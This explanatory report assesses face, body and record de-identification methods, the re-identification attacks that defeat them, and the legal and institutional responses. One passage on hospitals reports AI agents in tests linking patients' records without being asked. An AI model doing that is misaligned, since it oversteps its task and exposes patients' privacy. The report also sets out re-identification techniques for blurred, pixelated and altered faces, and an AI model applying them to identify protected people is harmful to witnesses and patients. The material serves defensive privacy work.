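Layering redaction methods helps, because each step works only on the previous step's output and can't restore lost information. But unless one of the steps removes all information about the face, the final image still depends on it. An attacker who knows the steps can apply them to thousands of strangers' faces and train a model on the results, as Zhai and colleagues did to get past JPEG compression. Even if the publisher picks the steps at random for each picture, the attacker can train on a random mixture of them.

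Random noise makes it possible to calculate how much damage is enough. Suppose the average colour of each of the 196 blocks in the pixelated portrait varies between faces with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, and the publisher adds noise with a standard deviation of 60. Each block can then supply at most

½ · log₂(1 + 20² / 60²) = 0.076 bits,

and all 196 together at most about 15 bits. A real attacker would get less, because neighbouring blocks tend to have similar shades. Even so, noise three times as strong as the signal doesn't guarantee safety on a march of 2,000 people, where 11 bits are enough to pick one.

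For video, the experts suggested changing the blur over time so that clues can't accumulate. This can backfire if every frame has fresh noise and software can align the face, because averaging 250 frames then cuts the noise from 60 grey levels to about 4.

anlen and Ivens don't promise permanent protection. They describe the aim as friction, which means making identification costly enough that harm becomes unlikely. That may be adequate when the only likely attacker is a curious stranger. It is a poor defence for a witness whose picture a government might keep for twenty years.

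The experts' other idea was to replace the face with an AI-generated one and then blur it, so that anyone who reversed the blur would find a stranger. In a test on footage of a child crying in an ambulance, the new face was that of an older man who seemed to be screaming in pain. Ivens and anlen fear that such edits could damage the credibility of evidence, or that the new face might resemble a real person. The blur adds little because the protection comes from the replacement, and the strength of that protection depends on whether the generator used the original face.

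### Faces that a network alters

Some programs delete the face and let a generator fill the gap from the surroundings, so the new face can depend on the old one only through any hints the generator receives. DeepPrivacy, for example, receives five points that mark the position of the face. *HYDRO* (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approach protects people well but often loses their expression, gaze and age. Losing gaze can be a problem for road safety researchers, who may need to know whether a pedestrian was looking at the car.

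Other programs take the real face as input and change only the features that identify the person. They preserve more of the original face, and face recognition systems seldom match their output to the original. Rosberg and colleagues attacked seven such programs, including their own, by training a network for each one on pairs of original and altered faces. They then tested whether each network could restore faces from a standard collection of videos.

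The table gives the percentage of restored faces that recognizers matched to the right person, averaged over five recognizers. The lenient setting wrongly accepts one in 1,000 comparisons between different people as matches, and the strict setting one in 100,000.

| Program | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100 | 97 |
| G2Face | 100 | 89 |
| FaceDancer | 99 | 87 |
| SimSwap | 97 | 79 |
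| FIVA | 94 | 72 |
| RiDDLE | 47 | 17 |
| HYDRO | 8 | 2 |

HYDRO, the researchers' own program, alters the face, adds a little random noise to destroy leftover traces of identity, and uses a second network to clean up the picture. The attack on HYDRO was adaptive, because the attacking network had trained on HYDRO's finished output.

Rosberg and colleagues correctly argue that nobody can recover the exact picture from before the noise without knowing the noise, but an attacker needs only enough information to choose between candidates. HYDRO still takes the real face as input, and 8% of the restored faces matched, so a stronger attack might match more.

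HYDRO may have another weakness, because its training rewards the generator for making the new face's embedding as different as possible from the old one. Recognizers of this kind place embeddings on a sphere, where the point furthest from any other is directly opposite, so (0.6, −0.8) would become (−0.6, 0.8). An attacker could recover the original embedding by flipping the signs back. Rosberg warned about this in a doctoral thesis, according to forumNordic's *Face De‑Identification After Blurring*. The restoration attack does not measure this risk. Choosing the new identity at random would avoid the problem.

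Someone who can tamper with a picture before a de-identification program alters it may be able to make the program fail. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, added disturbances that made the recognizer inside FIVA misjudge the face. Recognizers then matched 20% of the altered faces to the right person, up from 0.2%. When the attacker had to design the disturbances with a recognizer other than FIVA's, the best match rate was 9%. Slightly smoothing the picture first weakened attacks that relied on fine noise. The threat matters most for services that process other people's uploads, since a newspaper usually controls its own originals.

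### Restoring a face with a key, and without one

Some programs hide a face with a secret key and let an authorized person restore the original with the same key, for example so that police can identify a suspect in CCTV footage. Such a picture is at best pseudonymized, because whoever holds the key can trace it to the person.

*Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) describes a method that turns a face into a grid of random-looking numbers, uses a key to flip the signs of some of them, and turns the result into a different face. When faces were restored with the right key, one face recognizer accepted 70.5% of them as the original person and another accepted 38.8%. A key that was wrong by a single bit produced someone else's face. G2Face, another method tested in the paper, restored the original face even with a wrong key, because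 it hides a copy of that face inside the new image.

Trying wrong keys is a weak test of a face-protection method, because an attacker can train a network to reverse the protection without the key. Kashyap and Ali attacked ten methods this way in *GAN-Invert* (2026). Their attacker knows which method the publisher used but has neither the key nor the originals. The attacker applies the method to public photographs with a key of their own and trains a network to reverse it.

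Before the attack, a recognizer correctly identified 19.5% of the protected faces from a gallery of 1,000 people. After the attack, its accuracy averaged 87%, and the lowest result for any method was 75%. It identified 80% of the faces protected by RiDDLE, which had resisted wrong keys in Labarbarie and colleagues' test. Searching 5,000 people instead of 1,000 reduced accuracy by about 13%. Training took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about $12 at the rental price that Kashyap and Ali quote.

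All ten methods were set so that software could still judge age, sex, race and expression correctly about 89% of the time. Stronger changes made restoration unreliable but lowered that accuracy to below 60%. Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because age, sex and race are clues to identity.

Kashyap and Ali also give a proof that a network can reverse any method that changes pictures only to a limited degree. The proof assumes that two different faces never produce the same protected picture, which is the point in question. Pixelation breaks that assumption because many different blocks of pixels have the same average. The experiments are good evidence against these ten methods, but not against every method that keeps a picture useful.

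### Bodies that a network replaces

Replacing a body also protects a person only to the extent that the generator lacks information about the original. MOSAIC gives its generator the shape of the gap in every frame. Umair and colleagues found that DeepPrivacy2, which redraws the body in place, left the outline almost unchanged. The gait recognizer was right for 37.1% of DeepPrivacy2's output and 38.2% of the original outlines.

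MIRAGE sends its generator a rectangle and a simplified skeleton instead. It converts each skeleton to standard body proportions, distorts it slightly and smooths its movement. Umair and colleagues attacked these skeletons directly, using 5,375 walking sequences from 50 people. A fixed method that compared simple measurements named the right person 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.9% by chance. A network trained on the altered skeletons named the right person 26.2% of the time and included them in its top five guesses 58% of the time. On unaltered skeletons, a network of the same kind scored 90.3%.

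MIRAGE would have looked almost perfect under the fixed method alone. It still leaks some information because its purpose requires a synthetic bystander to walk, turn and gesture roughly as the real one did.

### Hiding in a group

Publishers of records sometimes aim for k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced in 1998. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* records. A hospital could replace birth dates with ten-year bands and shorten postcodes until each combination covers five patients. Someone who knows a neighbour's age and address would then find five matching records and have a one in five chance of picking the right one.

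K-anonymity makes the records in a group identical on details such as age and postcode, but it doesn't protect the other columns. If all five patients in a group have the same diagnosis, anyone who knows a neighbour is in that group learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Combining two releases can also reveal a diagnosis. Suppose a woman visited two hospitals, and each published a group of five that includes her. If cancer is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, anyone who knows about both visits learns that she has it.

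The publisher must also guess which details an attacker could know. In Netflix's data, any film rating could help identify someone, so the company would have had to coarsen nearly everything.

Newton, Sweeney and Malin adapted the idea to photographs in 2005 with a method called k-same, which replaces each face with the average of *k* similar faces:

*x̄* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₖ) / *k*.

All *k* people in a group get the same published face, so a recognizer matching it to the originals can be right at most one time in *k*, however good it is. This limit holds only if each person appears once in the collection. A video, or an album with several pictures of someone, gives the attacker several different groups to compare.

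The average also depends on every face in it. An attacker who has the exact pictures of four people in a group of five can multiply the average by five and subtract those four pictures to recover the fifth. If the publisher rounded the average to whole grey levels, the recovered face is off by at most 2.5 levels per pixel. Few attackers would have those exact pictures, but the publisher can't rule it out. A company that narrows a protest photograph to five employees may also punish all five.

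### A limit on what one person's data can change

Differential privacy allows a release to depend on each person's data, but only up to a fixed limit. A program *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*).

In differential privacy, the parameter ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0, the release can't depend on anyone's data. At ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a person's data as without it.

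Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that a man is in a hospital's dementia study, or odds of 1 to 9. A release with ε = 1 can raise these odds to at most 2.72 to 9, or a probability of 23%. With ε = 0.1 the probability could reach 10.9%, and with ε = 10 it could reach 99.96%. These limits hold regardless of the neighbour's other data or computing power. Of the protections for statistics discussed here, this one comes closest to passing the thought experiment.

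A hospital can make its published counts differentially private by adding random noise with a typical size of 1/ε to each count. With ε = 0.1, a count is typically off by about 10, which hardly matters for 12,000 diabetics but ruins a count of 12 patients with a rare disease. The ε values of separate releases also add up, so ten releases with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 10. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau used ε = 17.14 for its redistricting tables on people, under a slightly looser version of differential privacy, and the formal limit at that level guarantees very little by itself.

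Differential privacy doesn't hide what is true of a whole group. If a study finds that smokers get lung cancer, people will think a particular smoker is at risk whether or not that smoker took part.

Its protection also depends on what counts as one person's data, as the failure of DP Snow showed. The survey *Face De-identification* (2024) lists work by Fan on pixelation with differential privacy. Fan's method treats two pictures as neighbours if they differ in at most *m* pixels. It averages blocks of *b* × *b* pixels and adds noise of size

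255*m* / (*b*²ε).

With blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, *m* = 16 and ε = 1, the noise is about 16 grey levels, so the picture stays recognizable. But this hides only what any 16 pixels looked like. To hide the whole face in the 224 × 224 portrait, *m* has to cover all 50,176 pixels. The noise then grows to about 50,000 grey levels on a 0–255 scale, which would make the result as uninformative as a black box. Differential privacy therefore works well for statistics about many people, but it can't make a useful portrait of one person anonymous.

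### The methods compared

The last column of the table describes whether better software, more computing power or more data would help an attacker.

| Method | What survives | Known attack | Would a stronger attacker do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of a fixed colour, original deleted | Surroundings, size and movement of the box | Matching by body, place or box size; finding another copy | Not at seeing under the box |
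| Box drawn over text that stays in the file | Everything | Copy and paste | No need, anyone can do it |
| Deleted text with the spacing kept | Width of the gap, small letter shifts | Checking which names fit | Yes, with a shorter list of names |
| Blur or pixelation | Coarse shapes and colours | Lookup, trained recognizers, restoration | Yes, greatly |
| Several layers of damage | Less, but rarely nothing | Training on the same layers | Yes, at a higher cost |
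| New face made without the old one | Position of the face, surroundings, body | Matching by body, gait or place | Not at recovering the face |
| New face altered from the old one | Expression, gaze, traces of identity | Networks trained to reverse it | Yes, greatly |
| Altered face with a key | The original, for the key holder | Trained reversal, theft of the key | Yes, greatly |
| k-anonymity | Coarse details, exact diagnoses | Groups that share a diagnosis, overlapping releases | Yes, with more data |
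| k-same | The average of *k* faces | Subtracting known faces, comparing groups | Yes, with more pictures |
| Differential privacy | Noisy statistics | Inference about whole groups | Not beyond the limit that ε sets |

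## What institutions that release images and records should change

The legal tests depend on how likely identification is in practice, and no law requires a redaction to withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. A method can therefore meet the tests today and fail to protect people in ten years. Institutions that want to protect people for longer have to do more than the law requires.

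### The European test

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. The test in its Recital 26, an explanatory passage before the rules, is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and how technology is developing. Draft guidelines from the EDPB, drawing on European case law, exclude methods that are impossible, illegal or would take disproportionate effort. The exclusion for illegal methods doesn't apply where there is good evidence that people ignore the prohibition, or where the ban exists only in a contract.

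In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, confirmed that pseudonymized data is not personal data for everyone in every case, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them, pseudonymized, to the auditors Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them. The court held that the SRB had to tell people about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because that duty applies when an organization collects the data and depends on what that organization knows. The court also held that a personal opinion always relates to the person who expressed it.

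A hospital therefore has to tell patients who will receive their scans, even if the recipients can't identify anyone. A publisher gains little from the ruling because the EDPB treats data as personal for the sender too if it is reasonably likely to reach someone who might be able to identify the person, and anyone can see a photograph on a news site.

The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous. The data should contain no unique combination of details about one person, nobody should be able to link it to other data about that person, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about them from it. Data that meets all three is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. Almost any recognizable photograph of a marcher fails the first criterion.

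Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everybody in it, so a low average re-identification rate isn't enough. The EDPB also warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, since motives change and people can identify someone by accident. That conflicts with risk estimates, like those of El Emam and colleagues, that multiply the chance of success by the chance that someone tries. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to the law blog Inside Privacy (2026), so the final text may differ.

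In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Data would not necessarily have been personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Data protection regulators objected. In October 2026, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization. The Council of the EU's announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026), presents their position as a simplification of the rules. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*, so the old definition applies for now.

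Britain's ICO similarly requires the chance of identification to be "sufficiently remote", according to the lawyer Lucy Cuthbert's summary of its March 2025 guidance. *What ICO guidance on anonymization means for health orgs*, an article from the law firm McDermott, calls the British approach a "whose hands?" test because the answer depends on who holds the data. The ICO doesn't expect publishers to consider purely hypothetical risks, but it advises stronger protection for data released publicly than for data shared with known recipients.

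### A list of 18 identifiers

HIPAA gives American hospitals two options for de-identifying data. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify a patient. Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical expertise must find, and document, that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small.

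The Safe Harbor list includes full-face photographs "and any comparable images". That covers a portrait but probably not a patient photographed from behind, and it is unclear whether it covers a head scan from which software can draw a face. The list's examples of biometric identifiers include fingerprints and voice prints but not gait, ribs or the shape of the brain. The final entry covers any other unique identifying characteristic. A cautious hospital could read that to include ribs, but then it could never publish a chest X-ray under Safe Harbor.

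Free text is an even bigger gap. A hospital can delete every name, date and address from a doctor's note and still leave the patient's occupation and a description of an unusual accident. When Wen and Li masked names in interviews, AI agents still identified most of the people they had identified before. The rule about actual knowledge should catch the obvious cases, but only if somebody at the hospital notices the clue. The US health department's own example is a record that gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.

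Expert Determination suits images and notes better than Safe Harbor because an expert can consider faces, gait and free text together. But the result depends on what kind of attacker the expert assumes, as the dispute over the Heritage Health Prize data showed.

### Changes and the evidence for them

In the table, "tested" means experiments have measured the attack or the protection. "Inference" means the change follows from such experiments, but nobody has tried it. Even for the tested changes, there seems to be no study of whether institutions that adopted them exposed fewer people.

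| Institution | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms, human rights groups | Record no identifying detail | Expert opinion |
| Newsrooms, human rights groups | Film people seated and still | Inference |
| Newsrooms, human rights groups | Cover people with a fixed colour instead of blur | Tested |
| Courts, police, records offices | Delete the original values and check the exported file | Tested |
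| Hospitals | Replace every word that any of several name detectors flags | Tested |
| Hospitals, research repositories | Keep scans and notes under controlled access | Expert opinion |
| Hospitals, research repositories | Limit what AI agents can link inside secure systems | Inference |
| Statistical agencies | Add noise under one budget for all releases | Tested |
| Software vendors | Warn users that blur doesn't hide identity | Expert opinion |
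| Software vendors | Offer a separate tool for hiding identity | Inference |
| All | Attack the protected data before release | Tested |
| All | Count earlier releases as part of the risk | Tested |
| All | Review old releases | Expert opinion |
| All | Plan for the loss of keys and originals | Expert opinion |

### Newsrooms and human rights groups

In 2024, Human Rights Watch changed how it films people who need anonymity for their safety. According to anlen and Ivens, who runs open source research at the organization, its teams try not to record identifying detail at all, rather than relying on darkness, blurring or later editing. The teams film people looking away from the camera or sitting behind an object, or film only their shadows, and they keep landmarks and other signs of the location out of the picture.

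If a face is never filmed, there is no original recording to steal, no mask that can slip for a few frames, and nothing for better software to restore. Keeping identifying details out of the shot would also have helped the employee whose kitchen window revealed which part of the city they were in.

A person filmed from behind while walking still shows their build and gait, and a moving shadow is close to the silhouettes that gait recognizers use. Filming someone seated and still, in loose clothes they don't usually wear, would hide more. The voice needs separate treatment. Shifting its pitch by a fixed amount can be reversed, much like a swirl applied to an image, so it is safer to have someone else read the words.

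Newsrooms often can't control the filming because a bystander took the picture. In those cases, they should cover faces with a fixed colour, and cover the whole person if clear pictures from the same day are likely to be online. They can also leave the picture out, and anlen and Ivens recommend publishing only pictures that have real value as evidence, instead of blurring and republishing by default.

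### Courts, police and records offices

The most common failure in this group is a box drawn over text that remains in the file. Replacing the words with a fixed-length placeholder before creating the document reliably prevents this. Staff should then check the exported file, which can still contain hidden text, earlier versions or a small preview of the original page even when the working copy looks right. Someone other than the person who made the redactions should open the file in a different program, search it for the redacted names and try to select the text under each box.

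The ICO's *Governance (post-deployment)*, British guidance on surveillance footage, lists blurring, masking and solid fill as ways to hide other people in a recording, and makes the choice depend on the circumstances and the quality of the footage. Given the results with Revelio and with recognizers trained on blurred faces, the guidance should list blurring only on the condition that someone has tested it on the particular footage.

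The UK government's guidance on police body cameras, *Safeguarding Body Worn Video Data*, treats redaction of the picture and of the sound as separate tasks. This is sensible because a box over a witness doesn't hide their identity if an officer says their name. The guidance discusses redacting recordings for people who ask for the data police hold about them. These people were usually at the scene and may already know who else was there, so redaction can't do much to hide a neighbour from them, but it is more useful for hiding the neighbour from anyone they might later show the recording to.

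### Hospitals and research repositories

Hospitals can publish data or control access to it. Under controlled access, researchers apply to use the data, and the hospital checks who they are and what they plan to study. A secure analysis environment is stricter. Researchers work on the hospital's own system and take away only results that staff have checked, so they can't copy the scans. If the system also blocks uploads, they can't bring in a gallery of named faces to match against the scans.

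The EDPB's draft guidelines give an example of how much access controls can achieve. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses with sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, kept under strong security so that staff cannot copy it. The institute assumes that the table may eventually leak through error or hacking, then asks whether anyone likely to receive it would know that a particular person is in it. Friends and relatives might, but they are very unlikely to get the leaked table, so linkage is not a realistic threat.

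The reasoning works for a table but not for head scans, because a stranger who obtained leaked scans could reconstruct the faces and search for them without knowing who took part in the study. Image repositories should therefore protect the scans themselves as well as control access to them, at least by removing or replacing faces where the research allows it. A signed promise not to re-identify anyone is useful but not enough on its own, since the European Data Protection Board regards contracts only as a supplement to technical measures.

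The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has tightened access to genetic data. Since January 2025 it has required researchers who use human genomic data from its controlled repositories to keep the data on systems that meet a federal security standard. In April 2025 it barred institutions in several countries, including China and Russia, from those repositories. But anyone can download the NIH's ChestX-ray14, the X-ray collection in which Packhäuser and colleagues matched patients by their ribs.

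Even in a hospital's secure system, an AI agent could link patients' records without being asked, as some agents did in tests by Ko and colleagues. Administrators could keep tables separate unless a study needs them together, and give agents a standing instruction to protect privacy, which greatly reduced such linking for one model.

For notes and reports, hospitals should concentrate on finding names rather than inventing better substitutes, as Maier and colleagues recommend. In their test on emails, software that replaced a word only if every detector agreed it was a name caught just 4% of name words, and the matching attack succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% when any one detector was enough. The detectors found 99% of the words in people's names in English news and other documents, but only 88% in Arabic, so a hospital should test them on its own letters.

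Institutions can then choose substitutes to suit the purpose. Software that sorts passages of a discharge letter into sections scored 0.749 on the original letters. Its score fell by 0.072 with realistic substitute names, but by only 0.038 with labels such as "person". Realistic substitutes did better in tasks that depend on individual words.

### Statistical agencies

Salary totals can reveal individual salaries, just as census tables can reveal individual answers. In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000 a year, and an internal report gives the total for five of them as €480,000. Subtracting one from the other shows that the sixth earns €70,000.

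Differential privacy adds noise to published totals so that they don't reveal any one person's data. The noise has to be about as large as the most one person could add to the total. For salaries, that might be €100,000, which would make the total for six engineers nearly useless but change the total for 6,000 engineers with the same average pay by only about 0.02%. Agencies should therefore publish fewer figures about very small groups and accept the noise in figures about large ones.

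An agency also needs a single privacy budget for all its releases, because the limits on separate tables add up. It sets the total ε first, divides it among the planned tables, and stops releasing tables when it has used the total. The budget has to include special tables made for individual researchers. It can't cover exact tables the agency has already published from the same data, because a table without noise has no finite ε.

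The EDPB's draft guidelines include a test similar to differential privacy. An agency runs its anonymization with and without a person's record and checks whether an outsider can infer the same thing about that person both times. If so, the inference comes from knowledge about the population. If the inference is possible only with the record included, the EDPB considers that the output relates to the person. The test is a practical one for agencies to run on people with unusual records, who are the most exposed.

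### Software vendors

Zhai and colleagues recommend that photo-editing programs display a warning beside Gaussian blur and similar filters against relying on them to hide faces. They argue that a warning would protect users and reduce vendors' legal risk without restricting ordinary uses of blur. They sent their findings to OpenCV, PyTorch, Adobe, Apple and the US Federal Trade Commission. Apple, PyTorch and Adobe had acknowledged the report by publication, but the paper describes no resulting product changes.

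anlen and Ivens make a similar point about YouTube, which added its blurring tool after campaigning by the human rights group WITNESS, where anlen works. The tool now risks promising more protection than it gives.

Nobody has tested whether such warnings change what people do, and users often click past them. A separate command for hiding identity might work better. It would paint the selected area in a fixed colour, remove previews and location data, and save a new file without the original pixels. People could still use blur to soften a background.

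### Testing before release

Institutions should test their protected data by trying to re-identify the people in it, which reveals more than checking whether the pictures look anonymous. They should use the exact process that will produce the release, train a recognition model on the results, and search a list of candidates as short as a real attacker might have. The ICO calls its motivated intruder test a good starting point, and it is one for documents and captions. But an intruder with internet access and a few hours is less able to identify people in filtered images than a neural network trained on the filter's output.

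Even a perfect result needs enough test cases behind it. If the attack fails on all *n* people in a test, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05,

which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. A test on 97 faces, as many as in the Revelio experiment, can therefore rule out only success rates above about 3%. In a release of 10,000 faces, that could mean 300 identified people. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 faces with no successes at all, and the result applies only to the attack that the tester used.

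For single photographs, anlen and Ivens suggest asking AI tools what would help identify the person. This is a quick way to find a street sign or a distinctive coat that an editor missed. However, the editor shouldn't send the unprotected original to an outside service, and a model's refusal to answer doesn't mean the picture is safe to release.

The EDPB wants organizations to document both the anonymization and the tests, and to keep the documents. This documentation makes later reviews much easier, because reviewers can rerun the old test with a newer attack. The EDPB also advises organizations to leave a safety margin in case attackers become more capable.

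### Earlier releases and old pictures

Institutions should test each new release for re-identification together with whatever is already public, because an attacker can combine the two. An institution can't know everything that is available, but it can at least check its own archive, other coverage of the same event, and datasets with similar patients.

An old release can also become less safe even if it hasn't changed. The EDPB says that if the chance of identification rises above an insignificant level, anonymous data becomes personal data again and whoever processes it is accountable for that. Organizations that relied on the previous European guidance, from 2014, don't have to repeat their assessments now, but the EU regulators consider periodic review good practice. The GDPR allows countries to exempt journalism from many of its rules, so the legal duty may not apply to a newspaper's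 archive, even though the people in its pictures are still at risk.

Few organizations could recheck an archive of a million photographs, so it would make sense to start with blurred or pixelated pictures of people who are still in danger, such as witnesses and protesters in countries where the same government is still in power. The publisher can remove these pictures or cover the faces with solid boxes, and warn the people shown if it can do so safely. Changing the file doesn't affect copies others have saved, and a visible replacement can draw attention to what it hides. Taking down several old pictures at once, without an announcement, would reveal less about which person prompted the review.

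### Planning for a breach

Protection that depends on a secret, such as a hospital's list of patient codes or a newsroom's unredacted originals, ends when the secret leaks. In an EDPB example, a media company's poorly secured servers hold information that could identify people in its data. Hackers who intercepted the data could probably break into those servers too, so the company improves its security before testing again whether the data is anonymous.

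After an incident, the organization has to work out whether it must tell the people affected and whether it must report a data breach to the regulator, for which the GDPR generally allows 72 hours. That is hard without a list of which releases each key or original could expose if it leaked. Organizations should make this list beforehand, store originals apart from published copies, and delete originals they will never need. For someone in hiding, agreeing in advance on how to send a warning may be more useful than waiting for a formal notice.

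### Objections

Heavy redaction can hide misconduct as easily as it protects witnesses. Automatic tools make this worse. On English court judgments, the detectors that Maier and colleagues recommend found 99.6% of the words in people's names, but they also replaced 15% of the harmless words. A court could have a clerk restore the harmless words and use consistent labels such as "witness 2" so that readers can follow who did what. It could also publish the reason for each redaction and let a judge compare the redacted version with the original when someone challenges a redaction. This takes staff time, which courts may not have, so protecting witnesses still limits the public's access to records to some extent.

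Protecting privacy can also make research harder. Defacing head scans made AI-written reports on them much worse. Controlled access slows studies, can exclude people without an established institution behind them, and makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Packhäuser and colleagues could show that X-rays identify patients partly because a large collection was public. But controlled access can give researchers better data than an open release, since the hospital doesn't have to degrade scans that stay on its system. Repositories could also admit people who want to test the privacy of the data, and publish a small set of scans from volunteers who understand the risk.

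Small organizations worry about cost. Generative replacement, as anlen and Ivens point out, is out of reach for groups without expensive software and for people who have to redact on the go. Opaque boxes are cheaper than the alternatives, and turning the camera away costs nothing. A small newsroom won't have the skills for testing, although the computing can be cheap, as it was for Kashyap and Ali. Larger organizations or regulators could run the tests and publish which methods failed. Testers may have trouble getting the attack code, because Zhai and colleagues plan to share theirs only with researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

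Publishing such results could help attackers, and anlen and Ivens warn that protective techniques are especially fragile once someone has described them in detail. This is a good reason to prefer methods that don't depend on secrecy, such as a solid box.

anlen and Ivens fear that covering faces with black squares removes human presence. This is the hardest objection to answer, because pictures help counter denial partly by making people care. They think audiences might get used to the squares but aren't sure. Showing people's hands, their posture or a place far from their home could keep some human presence, though each can also help identify them. Some witnesses will want to show their faces anyway. An organization can respect that choice if it explains that the picture will stay in circulation and that the face may be easier to identify in ten years than now.
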